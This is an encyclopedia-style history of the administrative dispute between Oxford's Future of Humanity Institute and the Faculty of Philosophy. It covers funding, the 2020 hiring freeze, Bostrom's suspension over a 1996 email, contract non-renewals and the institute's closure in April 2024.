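# The dispute between the Future of Humanity Institute and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 2020–2024

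## How FHI was housed, funded and staffed at Oxford, 2005–2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. Its researchers studied humanity's long-term prospects, particularly the risks of extinction and the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. It was administratively part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), and the two had a long dispute over FHI's freedom to hire, raise money and run its own affairs. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

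That sequence comes from FHI's closing statement, which the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces. Oxford's three-sentence public account gives no reason beyond a regular review of how the University structures its research, so nearly all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. The fullest history is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's Final Report. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former colleagues for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Oxford answered his detailed questions with the statement it had already issued.

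### A three-year project

Bostrom, a Swede who had studied physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy, was a postdoctoral fellow at the Faculty when he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur interested in the future. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. FHI's share was meant to last three years, but with extensions it totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body spanning Oxford's faculties.

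The Faculty was involved in FHI's appointments from the beginning. Sandberg's job interview took place before Faculty staff in the Faculty's Ryle Room. For some years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and it shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a natural ally. It depended on project money, including a European Union grant for work on human enhancement and later a contract with the reinsurer Amlin. Sandberg recalls that staff felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes to research less relevant topics to bring in money. They found this irksome, but it also made FHI look like an ordinary part of a philosophy faculty.

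### Where an institute sits in Oxford's structure

The University of Oxford, a lay corporation, is the only legal party on the Oxford side. Outside bodies contract with it even when they are paying for a single researcher in a single unit. When the British government bought the services of one Covid-19 research assistant in 2021, for instance, the Cabinet Office's *Award of contract for the Provision of Covid-19 Blavatnik Dedicated OxCGRT Research* (2021) went to "The Chancellor Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford". FHI's contracts are not public, but the University almost certainly employed FHI's staff and owned its grants under the same arrangement.

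FHI was formally a group inside the Faculty of Philosophy, which belongs to the Humanities Division. The University of Oxford's *Statute VII* (2002) places four divisions, each managed by a board, below the University's governing Council, and the faculties below the divisions. It provides for divisions, faculties, sub-faculties, departments and a Department for Continuing Education, but has no category for research institutes. A few institutes, including the Rothermere American Institute, once had their own Council regulations, until the University of Oxford's *Regulations for Other University Bodies* deleted them. FHI appears never to have had such regulations.

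FHI's researchers did not automatically become members of the Faculty either. Under the statute, membership comes with posts such as professor, associate professor and departmental lecturer, but not with contract research posts. A faculty board may admit other people because of their work, or make them associate members, but associate members cannot vote in faculty board elections. FHI could therefore grow a great deal without gaining any say in the body that administered it.

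The working powers are in the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002*. A divisional board has general oversight of budgets, space and staffing. It approves the academic appointments and reappointments that its units make, and it oversees fundraising and relations with outside funders. Day-to-day responsibility for budgets and staffing passes down to the units, which in FHI's case meant the Faculty. The chair and vice-chair of the Faculty's board both sit on the Humanities Board by right, so an appeal from FHI to the division would have reached a table at which the Faculty already had two seats. (Oxford has amended both texts many times, and details may have differed in FHI's day.)

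The regulations do not define "academic staff", so it is unclear whether a two-year research post at FHI needed the division's approval or only the Faculty's. They also do not specify who may close an institute. A divisional board can review its units and consider proposals to reorganise them, with a recommendation to Council, but FHI was only part of a unit. No published Oxford rule covering its closure has been found. Some other British universities do have written procedures, at least for setting up centres. Loughborough University's *Procedures for the Establishment and Designation of Research Groupings* (2019) require formal approval for any research centre or institute. The University of Essex's *Policy and procedures for approving and monitoring centres* ties each centre to one sponsoring department for management, even if its members come from several. FHI had a similar arrangement,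 but no one has shown that it was set out in a document.

FHI's researchers had an unusual amount of academic freedom, but the institute never had managerial autonomy, and its staff's complaints are mostly about the lack of it. Academic freedom lets researchers choose their questions and publish what they find. Oxford undertakes to protect it even against donors, and the University of Oxford's *Guidance for University staff for the acceptance of donations and research funding* makes this one of the concerns in deciding what money to take. At FHI, this freedom included having no teaching duties and, as time went on, little pressure to publish in conventional journals. Managerial autonomy would have let FHI appoint people, set their pay, sign contracts and run its own accounts. Control over appointments also gives some influence over research. Sandberg writes that outside Faculty members on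 the appointment panels limited some early research hires, because candidates had to produce work those members could follow.

### The 308 emails

A grant passes through several offices at Oxford before anyone can spend it. A central team helps researchers prepare and submit applications and accept awards, according to a University of Oxford job description. In 2021/22 the University accepted awards worth over £800 million. After acceptance comes a separate stage, which the University of Oxford research support site calls "Research project set-up", so researchers may still have no account to spend from after the University has accepted their grant. The University of Oxford's *Managing Financial Administration* explains that the department then handles day-to-day accounting, usually under its head of administration.

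One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg explains that it took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the University had approved it.

The administrator was Carrick Flynn. On 18 April 2024, two days after FHI closed, the user carrickflynn quoted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with FHI's supporters, and added "This was me." The comment appears below Pablo's post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The identification seems safe, since the account's owner claims to have spent three and a half years at FHI and the Final Report names Carrick Flynn in a photograph of FHI's AI governance team. In the same report, Bostrom recalls a "Carrick" who arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered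 for the lowest-level office tasks.

The email count comes from the person who did the work, and he insists that it is no exaggeration. But he also holds Oxford responsible for FHI's end, and nobody has published the emails. Neither he nor Sandberg identifies the year, the funder, the sum or the people at the other end of the emails. Without those details, it is impossible to tell how much of the trouble came from the Faculty's office, from rules that bind every Oxford department, or from FHI's own paperwork. The case does show that approval at the top of the University did not settle matters at lower levels.

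### Growth after 2017

FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI, came out in 2014. The most important new funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave £1.6 million in 2017. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (10 October 2018) announced the largest donation in the Faculty's history, up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures.

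Sandberg lists funding from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors that totals roughly £4.4 million up to 2016, excluding research grants from bodies such as the European Research Council. The new gift was worth up to three times as much.

The grant was for "up to" the full sum because the donors committed £6 million at the outset and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. Sandberg calls the funding generous and unrestricted, and compared with the Amlin contract it was, since FHI could choose its own research topics. But a large part of the money was for new staff, whom FHI could not appoint without the Faculty. By Sandberg's account, much of the grant stayed unspent, partly because of later freezes and partly because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring. Although this account comes from FHI's side, the second reason describes an overworked office and does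 not depend on the Faculty being hostile.

FHI was largest in the years just before the pandemic, when it had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. A floor plan from October 2019 shows the offices at their most crowded. The institute had an AI governance team from 2017 and a biosafety team, and in 2018 it launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at FHI. It also paid for doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. The Faculty of Philosophy's office was by then handling recruitment for biosecurity and machine learning. According to Ough, FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no headcount for the Faculty, so the size comparison is hard to check, but FHI's own list of projects clearly shows the mix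 of disciplines.

### Short contracts and difficult hires

FHI mostly hired people for two or three years at a time, by its own choice or at least as its own adaptation to Oxford. Sandberg writes that firing anyone at the University is "basically impossible", so FHI could take a chance on unproven researchers and part with those who did not fit only by using short contracts. He guesses that FHI offered extensions to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

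Short contracts made recruitment harder. In the thread under Pablo's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that mid-career academics, especially those with families, will seldom give up a tenured post for a short one. The contracts also made FHI dependent on a steady supply of approvals. If all 40 staff had been on such contracts and 30% had stayed on, FHI would have had to fill between nine and fourteen posts a year to keep its size. The true figure was probably lower, since Sandberg and a few other senior researchers stayed for well over a decade, but an institute that relies on short contracts shrinks quickly if hiring stops. FHI had adopted the model to gain flexibility, but it also gave the Faculty a great deal of leverage.

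Senior appointments were harder still. Sandberg describes hiring an established academic whose discipline belonged to another faculty as "nearly impossible to arrange". He also complains that the rules effectively required a conventional academic career, which sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Pay was also limited, even with a rich donor's support, because new recruits had to fit Oxford's salary structure, as Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of his chapter.

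### Friction before the freeze

FHI's friction with the Faculty's administration predated 2018. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI in 2011 and worked there as an administrator for four years, has written that the Faculty's head of administration was then a hated figure at the institute, "the petty administrative tyrant who was thwarting everything". Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him and set up monthly meetings to go through what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it was possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been making a lot of extra work for the head of administration. Afterwards he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

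Ó hÉigeartaigh was recalling his own success more than a decade later. His account has some support from carrickflynn, who divides the blame differently but credits him with "careful and difficult relationship management" and counts him among the people who kept FHI alive. Flynn did the same kind of work and compares it to standing between two belt grinders. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that monthly meetings would still have worked in FHI's later years, when both sides had become entrenched.

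The smaller disputes were typical of a large organisation. Ough reports that the University criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill.

Several former staff, speaking anonymously, told Ough that relations worsened when Chris Timpson became Faculty chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The staff may well be right about the timing. Bostrom, who would not discuss individuals, told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up. But 2018 was also the year of the £13.3 million gift and the Research Scholars Programme, and either would have given the Faculty more work and risk under any chair. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline was due to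 Timpson and how much to FHI becoming much bigger.

By 2019, it seems, FHI's staff could see the danger. One veteran told Ough about a brainstorming exercise that year on "existential risks" to FHI itself. Everyone put ideas into a shared document and voted them up or down. Many people proposed some version of "administrative headwinds", and among the specific items was "the hiring freeze". (Another entry warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents that nobody else read. It got ten votes, and the most popular entry got fifteen.)

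The mention of a freeze is odd because FHI's closing statement and the Final Report both date the freeze from 2020, and Ough himself puts it in late 2020. The veteran may have misremembered the year, or staff may have been listing a freeze they feared. There may also have been an earlier, more limited freeze, since Sandberg once writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural. The document would settle the matter, but it has never been published.

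## The freeze on hiring and fundraising, 2020–2022

FHI shrank sharply between late 2020 and 2022, although it had money to pay more people. The Faculty has never published its decision to impose the freeze or its reasons for doing so, and no freedom of information release on the subject is known. Most of what is known comes from former staff, job pages and grant records.

### When recruitment stopped

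In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed the Faculty for the freeze, whereas Ough writes that the University halted hiring in late 2020. He reports that the halt shocked FHI and applied to research scholars as well as other staff. A researcher who worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023 gave later dates on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranging from early to late 2021.

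FHI was still recruiting in autumn 2020. Its *Research Scholars Programme* web page gives 6 to 8 October as the expected interview dates. (The page doesn't give the year, but it mentions a week starting on 14 September, which was a Monday in 2020.) The researcher recalled receiving a job offer in late 2020 and starting in October 2021, among the last new people to join. By their account, the programme tried to recruit another group in January 2021 but could not. Recruitment therefore seems to have stopped between October 2020 and January 2021, although at least one person with an earlier offer arrived much later.

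Ough writes that the freeze occasionally eased after negotiations, though he gives no examples. Such easing could explain why Sandberg refers to "hiring freezes" in the plural.

It is harder to establish who made the decision. The University was the legal employer, so anyone whose post the Faculty blocked could fairly say that Oxford had blocked it. The former researcher blamed FHI's poor relationship with the Faculty but wrote that the University had disallowed hiring. FHI's closing statement is more specific, and FHI's senior staff had dealt with the Faculty directly. The Faculty is therefore more likely to have made the decision, but the Humanities Division may have approved the freeze or even asked for it.

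Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the restrictions were meant to stifle FHI's work. Their belief is good evidence of how bad relations had become, but weaker evidence of the Faculty's motives, since none of them is known to have seen its internal discussions.

The scope of the fundraising freeze is also unclear. In May 2020, before recruitment stopped, Open Philanthropy (2020) recommended two grants worth £1,298,023 so that FHI could hire future research scholars. It later recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid through the University. The former researcher dated this recommendation to April 2021, when the freeze was already in force. Perhaps the Faculty allowed an exception, or perhaps the funder approved the grant before Oxford had agreed to take it. The funder's records don't show when the University accepted the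 money. The researcher wrote that the programme had still not taken on any new scholars.

### The University's pandemic freeze

Oxford had a hiring freeze of its own in 2020, and one forum user suggested that FHI's troubles were just part of it. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) took effect on 21 April 2020 for an initial 12 months. It suspended recruitment to posts that the University paid for itself, unless a candidate already had an offer or the post met strict criteria. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *University staff applicants not informed of hiring freeze before applying* that many jobs were still being advertised, so candidates might learn of the freeze only after they had applied.

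Most of FHI's research posts should have been exempt from these rules. The protocol exempted research posts in grades 1 to 10 if external grants covered their full cost, and its summary table left their approval to the department, which for FHI was the Faculty. The University-wide rules therefore gave the Faculty no reason to stop FHI from hiring externally funded researchers, but the Faculty could still refuse approval.

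The protocol referred to "external grants", and much of FHI's money came from donations. But elsewhere it counted fully endowed posts as externally funded, which suggests that philanthropic money qualified. The rules for administrators were less clear. The main text exempted all posts in those grades that external grants paid for in full, whereas the table required the division or a central panel to approve externally funded support posts. FHI may therefore have had more trouble replacing operations staff than researchers.

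The timing counts more strongly against the pandemic explanation. FHI's autumn 2020 recruitment round took place about five months after the University's freeze began. The University then relaxed its central control just as FHI's freeze was starting. Its *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, which covers the mathematical, physical and life sciences, records that the University handed the protocol over to its divisions in November 2020. By June 2021 the MPLS division exempted fixed-term research and support posts with at least 80% external funding.

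FHI belonged to a different division, and the Humanities version of the 2020 rules is not available. However, the University of Oxford's undated page *Academic Appointments* states that humanities faculties need no divisional approval for externally funded research posts.

The former researcher had other reasons for thinking that FHI's freeze was separate. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also part of the Faculty, kept hiring. FHI relied heavily on philanthropists, so a shortage of University money was unlikely to have stopped its hiring. The researcher also cited the resignation letter of a senior colleague, who blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on the "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

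FHI once cited Covid itself, writing on its scholars' page that the date of the next recruitment round was uncertain "partly because of the ongoing COVID pandemic". The pandemic rules may have slowed some appointments, particularly in operations, but they covered only recruitment, so they cannot explain a ban on fundraising.

### How an institute with money shrinks

FHI's short contracts made a hiring freeze especially damaging. As an illustration, suppose an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts that end at an even rate, extends 30% of the contracts (Sandberg's estimate for FHI) and replaces nobody who leaves. In the first year 20 contracts end and six are extended, leaving 26 staff. After the second year 12 remain, and after the fourth about four. The institute would shrink this much without firing anyone, even if it had enough money to pay all 40 throughout.

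FHI's actual losses did not follow this pattern exactly. Some people left before their contracts ended, and the Faculty may not have allowed extensions at the usual rate during the freeze. Ough reports that the headcount had returned to its 2017 level by June 2022, but gives no number for either date. The researcher who left in January 2023 described FHI as having a handful of researchers.

Some of the fall came from the departure of the Governance of AI Program. Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up the program, and it grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg writes that it did so "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". That is plausible, because a growing team had an obvious reason to leave an institute that could not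 hire. But Sandberg did not lead the team, and his one-sentence explanation gives FHI's side only. GovAI may have had other reasons for leaving.

The departures also made work harder for those who remained. The former researcher's line manager left in mid-2022, and nobody took over. The researcher ran a regular online biosecurity seminar, which stopped when they cut their hours to one day a week. They left mainly because another organisation offered more management, support and strategy, and partly because they no longer wanted to be associated with FHI. The freeze contributed to the lack of support, but the researcher did not leave simply because a contract ran out.

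### How much money was left?

Sandberg said that much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, and one forum commenter concluded from this that FHI had at least £10 million "sitting in the bank" in 2020. That figure is probably too high, at least for this grant.

The donors later added to their initial £6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) lists awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years. By the last listed update, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this, or roughly £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of the period.

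This was the total committed since 2018, and by 2020 FHI had been spending for two years with its largest ever staff. It would have had £10 million of the grant left only if it had received the whole commitment in advance and spent almost none of it. Other grants, including the £1.3 million for research scholars, would have added to its balance. FHI could easily have had several million pounds available, but the true sum would appear only in its accounts, which are not public.

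The remaining £4 million or so of the 2018 award depended on "successful hiring", so FHI presumably could not claim it if it could not recruit. The hiring freeze could therefore have reduced FHI's income even without a separate ban on fundraising.

The commenter made a better point about the fundraising ban, which was unlikely to bankrupt FHI quickly. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, totaling about $20.4 million. FHI's more urgent problem was getting permission to spend such money on staff.

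Some support reached FHI without passing through the University. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations, paid through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that hosted projects linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). The grant's date is unclear. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* (2022) records a further £1.5 million, awarded to the same charity in December 2022, for offices that FHI shared with several other organisations. The funder seems to have been working around Oxford's restrictions, but there may be a more ordinary explanation, especially for the offices, since they were shared.

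### The Covid forecasting grant

The clearest example of a project that FHI lost to grant administration was a Covid forecasting project. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led it during the first wave of the pandemic. Its researchers advised officials from several governments, and Sandberg reports that it reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to give medium-range forecasts worldwide and warn of a possible second wave.

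A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion. Ough reports that the grant was too difficult for the University to accept, partly because it would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford. The expansion never happened. Kulveit was frustrated and told Ough that academia processed grants too slowly for a crisis. He began to worry that the same thing would happen with other risks FHI studied.

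FHI staff thought such delays could lead to deaths, which is possible if the forecasts were accurate and governments would have acted on them. The episode is unlikely to have been part of the freeze, however. If the aim was to warn of a second wave, the offer probably came before recruitment stopped in late 2020. Kulveit's explanation also doesn't depend on hostility from the Faculty, since any Oxford department might have found it difficult to hire outside engineers quickly with donated money.

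### Appeals and a resignation letter

FHI sought help from above the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge the University's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". He doesn't date the approach, and neither the funder nor the University has published an account of it. FHI may have thought that a major donor would get a better hearing than its own managers. To the Faculty, it could easily have looked like an attempt to use a donor's money to bypass the normal chain of authority.

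Some FHI staff thought Bostrom was part of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough, who later read the letter, found it gently worded but serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the University.

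The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and blamed effective altruism's culture of extreme openness. He estimated that it had "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute.

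No one can check Bostrom's estimate without knowing what FHI and the Faculty were negotiating at the time. The freeze was already months old, so the letter cannot have caused it. But the letter may have made the Faculty less willing to lift the freeze, by confirming from inside FHI that the institute had management problems.

The letter is also unusually good evidence about FHI itself. Cotton-Barratt wrote it more than two years before the closure, when he still hoped to change how the institute worked, and he had no obvious reason to defend the Faculty. It shows that a senior member of staff, whose own programme had suffered from the freeze, held Bostrom partly responsible for the bad relationship, though it doesn't show that the freeze was a reasonable response.

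According to the former researcher, the scholars' programme mostly stopped after its leader left. In more than a year at FHI, the researcher had almost no contact with Bostrom apart from one group call and one or two email threads, although their offices were twenty feet apart. The researcher could not tell whether Bostrom was unwilling or unable to act as director.

### The losses and review of 2022

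By 2022 FHI was struggling to manage its own operations. During the pandemic it had moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with GPI and several nonprofits. Regulations prevented FHI's staff from using the building's nap room. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, sometimes worked 22-hour days. She left in June after five years. The Faculty seconded a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours.

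The former researcher remembered the head of operations leaving slightly earlier in the year, but gave a similar account of what followed. All the operational support they saw afterwards came from the Faculty, which handled their reduction in hours and their resignation. FHI had long wanted more control over its administration, but now depended on the Faculty for even routine personnel matters.

FHI also lost the ability to update its website in 2022. Sandberg mentions this only in passing, to explain why the 2020 mission statement was the last one on the site. He gives no reason for the loss, so it could have been a deliberate restriction or a technical problem that nobody was left to fix. Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord still held a weekly seminar, which drew four to 15 people.

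In early 2022 the Faculty carried out a formal review of FHI. The former researcher is the main source for this. When another forum user suggested that it was probably part of a review of every department, the researcher replied that it concerned FHI specifically, citing conversations with colleagues and an email from the Faculty to FHI's staff. The email and the review's terms and findings are not public. The researcher never heard the outcome of the review, and a year later FHI still could not hire.

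## Suspension, non-renewed contracts and closure, 2023–2024

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In the email he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He called it "disgusting" in *Apology for an Old Email* (2023) and wrote that it did not represent his views then or now, but he left the question of whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability to people with more expertise.

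The University and the Faculty began an investigation within days. Before the investigation had finished, a University spokesperson condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible", according to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. On 13 January the Faculty Board published a one-paragraph statement about the email and the apology, saying that it did not moderate its members' opinions but rejected both the views and the language. Its chair emailed the statement to every philosophy student and told them where to find support.

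Those students were putting pressure on the Faculty. One black philosophy student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. The Faculty would have had to respond whatever it thought of FHI by then.

### A director barred from his institute

Ough reports that the University suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. He doesn't say when the suspension began, but it can't have lasted much more than seven months, since Bostrom published his apology on 9 January and the University sent him its findings on 10 August.

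FHI's staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute. Ough was told that the University refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director, Bostrom, who was not allowed to speak to them either. A former colleague called Bostrom "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests that he obeyed the ban.

This account comes from unnamed FHI staff, and Oxford has not given its own. Employers often forbid contact during an investigation to protect witnesses, so the ban may have been unrelated to the older dispute. It is harder to explain why the University left FHI with nobody it would talk to. Ough mentions no acting director, and Tanya Singh, who had run much of FHI's operations, had left the previous June.

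FHI continued its research in the meantime, helping to run a 2023 workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a human mind onto a computer) and publishing papers. But it had no one who could negotiate over its future.

The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. In an excerpt from the outcome letter, which Bostrom added to the end of his apology, the University wrote that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed the apology was sincere. It also referred to the distress he had caused and to his efforts to educate himself. Bostrom chose the excerpt and cut some words from the middle, so the full letter may have contained criticism or conditions. However, he returned to his official duties, which would have been unlikely if the University had found serious misconduct.

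### Plans to save FHI

FHI's senior staff spent the institute's last years looking for a way to save it. Ough describes four plans but doesn't date them, so some may have failed before the suspension.

One plan was for Bostrom to stay in charge of research and hand over management to a chief executive. This would have dealt with Owen Cotton-Barratt's complaint that Bostrom was a bad delegator. Ough doesn't say why the plan failed. FHI would presumably have needed the Faculty's approval to appoint a chief executive during the freeze, and that person would have worked under the same Faculty rules as Bostrom.

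Staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and hire their own employees. A college could have taken over FHI's administration while letting it keep the Oxford name. No college is known to have made an offer, and nobody has explained publicly why the idea went no further.

Independence was possible, since GovAI had left Oxford in 2021 and done well. FHI's staff were reluctant to follow because they valued their association with the University. Money may have been another obstacle, because funders had paid their grants through the University and it is unclear whether FHI could have taken the unspent money with it.

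The plan that seems to have gone furthest was a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, which held discussions with FHI. Ough reports that staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it. He doesn't describe what the Faculty is supposed to have done, and no document or named witness supports the claim.

The physicists may have had doubts about taking on an institute that did little physics and had a poor record with its current hosts. Physics and philosophy belong to different divisions of the University, so a transfer would probably have needed the agreement of both divisions. In that case the Faculty could have opposed the move openly through the normal process.

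### Contracts that would not be renewed

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty decided in late 2023, at most a few months after Bostrom's return, not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg writes that the Faculty "announced" the decision at that time, so at least some staff probably knew by the end of the year that their jobs were ending. The announcement is not public. Neither account gives the Faculty's reasons or the number of people affected.

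British law treats the non-renewal of a fixed-term contract as a kind of dismissal. The University of Bath tells its managers that ending any fixed-term contract is "a dismissal in law" and requires a fair process. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee who had worked for two years could, at the time, challenge such a dismissal as unfair. The employer would then have to show an acceptable reason, such as redundancy or misconduct, and a tribunal would decide whether it had acted reasonably.

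A non-renewal counts as redundancy if the employer needs fewer people, or no one, to do that kind of work. A contract to cover a colleague's maternity leave can end without a redundancy, because the post continues.

Under regulations from 2002, staff who have worked for four years or more on successive fixed-term contracts normally become permanent employees, unless the employer can objectively justify another fixed term. Sandberg had been at FHI for 18 years when it closed. He and a few senior colleagues may therefore have had stronger rights than "non-renewal" implies, depending on their contracts, which are not public.

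Oxford has its own procedure in addition to the law. Oxford University's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* requires every such contract to have a reason for being temporary, commonly that the post depends on an external research grant. As the end date approaches, the department must consider whether the need for the post has "ceased or diminished" in light of that reason. To remove someone for poor performance, the department must use a different procedure.

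For staff with at least two years' service, the timetable is as follows:

- At least four months before the contract ends, the department considers alternatives, including an open-ended contract for externally funded staff.
- At least three months before, it invites the employee to a meeting. The employee may bring a colleague or union representative and suggest ways to keep the post going. The department must consider these suggestions and offer help with finding another job at Oxford.
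- At least one month before, it confirms in writing that the contract will expire.

According to Oxford University's *Fixed-term contracts*, a more recent version of the rules, the final letter also covers redundancy pay and the right to appeal. Anyone who wins an appeal gets their job back with no loss of pay. The first document is undated and the second dates from after 2023, so the rules that applied to FHI's staff may have differed slightly.

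The Faculty had time to follow this procedure. For a contract ending on 16 April 2024, for example, it would have had to consider alternatives by mid-December, invite the employee to a meeting by mid-January and send the final letter by mid-March. A decision in late 2023 fits those dates, though the contracts' actual end dates are unknown.

The reason the Faculty gave is less clear. Externally funded posts usually end when the money runs out, but much of FHI's largest grant was never spent. An employer can also make people redundant because it has decided to stop the work they do, and tribunals do not usually judge whether such a decision was wise. So the Faculty could have followed every rule without explaining why it wanted FHI's work to stop. Neither FHI's closing statement nor Sandberg's history says the Faculty broke employment law, and there is no known tribunal case.

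### March and April 2024

In March 2024, a University IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, at his desk in Trajan House. The worker told him that "FHI is closing down" and that Hammond would have to give back his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't surprised to hear it from "the IT guy", because this was typical of how people were communicating by then.

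It seems odd that Hammond didn't already know, if the Faculty had announced the non-renewals months earlier. Ough doesn't say what sort of contract Hammond had, and Hammond may not have been among the staff the Faculty told. The non-renewals didn't determine when FHI would close. Contracts were due to end at different times, so the institute could have lasted in some form until the last one ran out. Bostrom seems to have expected this, since he told Ough he had imagined the Faculty would "let us bleed out". Closing FHI on a fixed date was therefore probably a separate decision, and nobody has said publicly when the University made it.

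Collecting the computer was routine. Oxford University expects departments to arrange the return of equipment about a month before a contract ends. The failure was that someone from IT reached Hammond before a manager did.

FHI's staff apparently knew the closing date by 12 April. The Oxford Times, a local newspaper, gives that as the publication date of the Final Report, in which Sandberg already writes in the past tense that the institute closed on 16 April. (He may have revised the text afterwards.)

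After Hammond and his colleagues left, University staff barred the other organisations in Trajan House from using the empty room. Toby Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends of the institute to a pub, the Holly Bush, for what they now call FHI's "wake". In his eulogy he called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough on its own, and pointed out that FHI had lasted far longer than its original three years. Ord then posted the closing statement on the website.

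Bostrom was abroad when FHI closed. His *CV* lists both his directorship and his Oxford professorship, which he had held since 2008, as ending in 2024. He doesn't say there whether he resigned from the professorship. In 2024 he also founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

### Oxford's two statements

Oxford has explained the closure in two short public statements. Cherwell published one in April 2024, in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The Oxford Times published the other, which Oxford later sent to Ough.

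| | Statement to Cherwell | Statement in the Oxford Times |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "Oxford University has taken the difficult decision" | "the decision was made" |
| The reason | None | Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" |
| FHI's home | "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy" | No mention of the Faculty |
| FHI's work | An important contribution to "the study of the future of humanity" | An important contribution to "this emerging field" |
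| Thanks | Thanks the research team | None |

The second statement is colder than the first. It omits the word "difficult", the thanks and any mention of the Faculty, and presents the closure as the result of a routine review. Both statements express some respect for FHI's research. The second, like a fuller version of the first, ends by predicting that researchers elsewhere in Oxford will continue work in the field.

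The change in wording may not mean much. The second statement was in circulation by 9 May 2024, at most a few weeks after the first. Oxford's press office may have wanted a more formal text once national newspapers started asking questions.

Neither statement mentions the freeze, the non-renewals, Bostrom or his email, and neither identifies who made the decision. The second refers to the University's "governance processes", but Oxford's published regulations contain no procedure for closing an institute like FHI, so it is unclear which processes these were. The Oxford Times reported that the Faculty had shut FHI down, whereas the statement to Cherwell attributed the decision to Oxford University. In its statement, FHI blamed the Faculty for the non-renewals but didn't identify who ordered the closure. Perhaps the Faculty proposed the closure and a higher body agreed.

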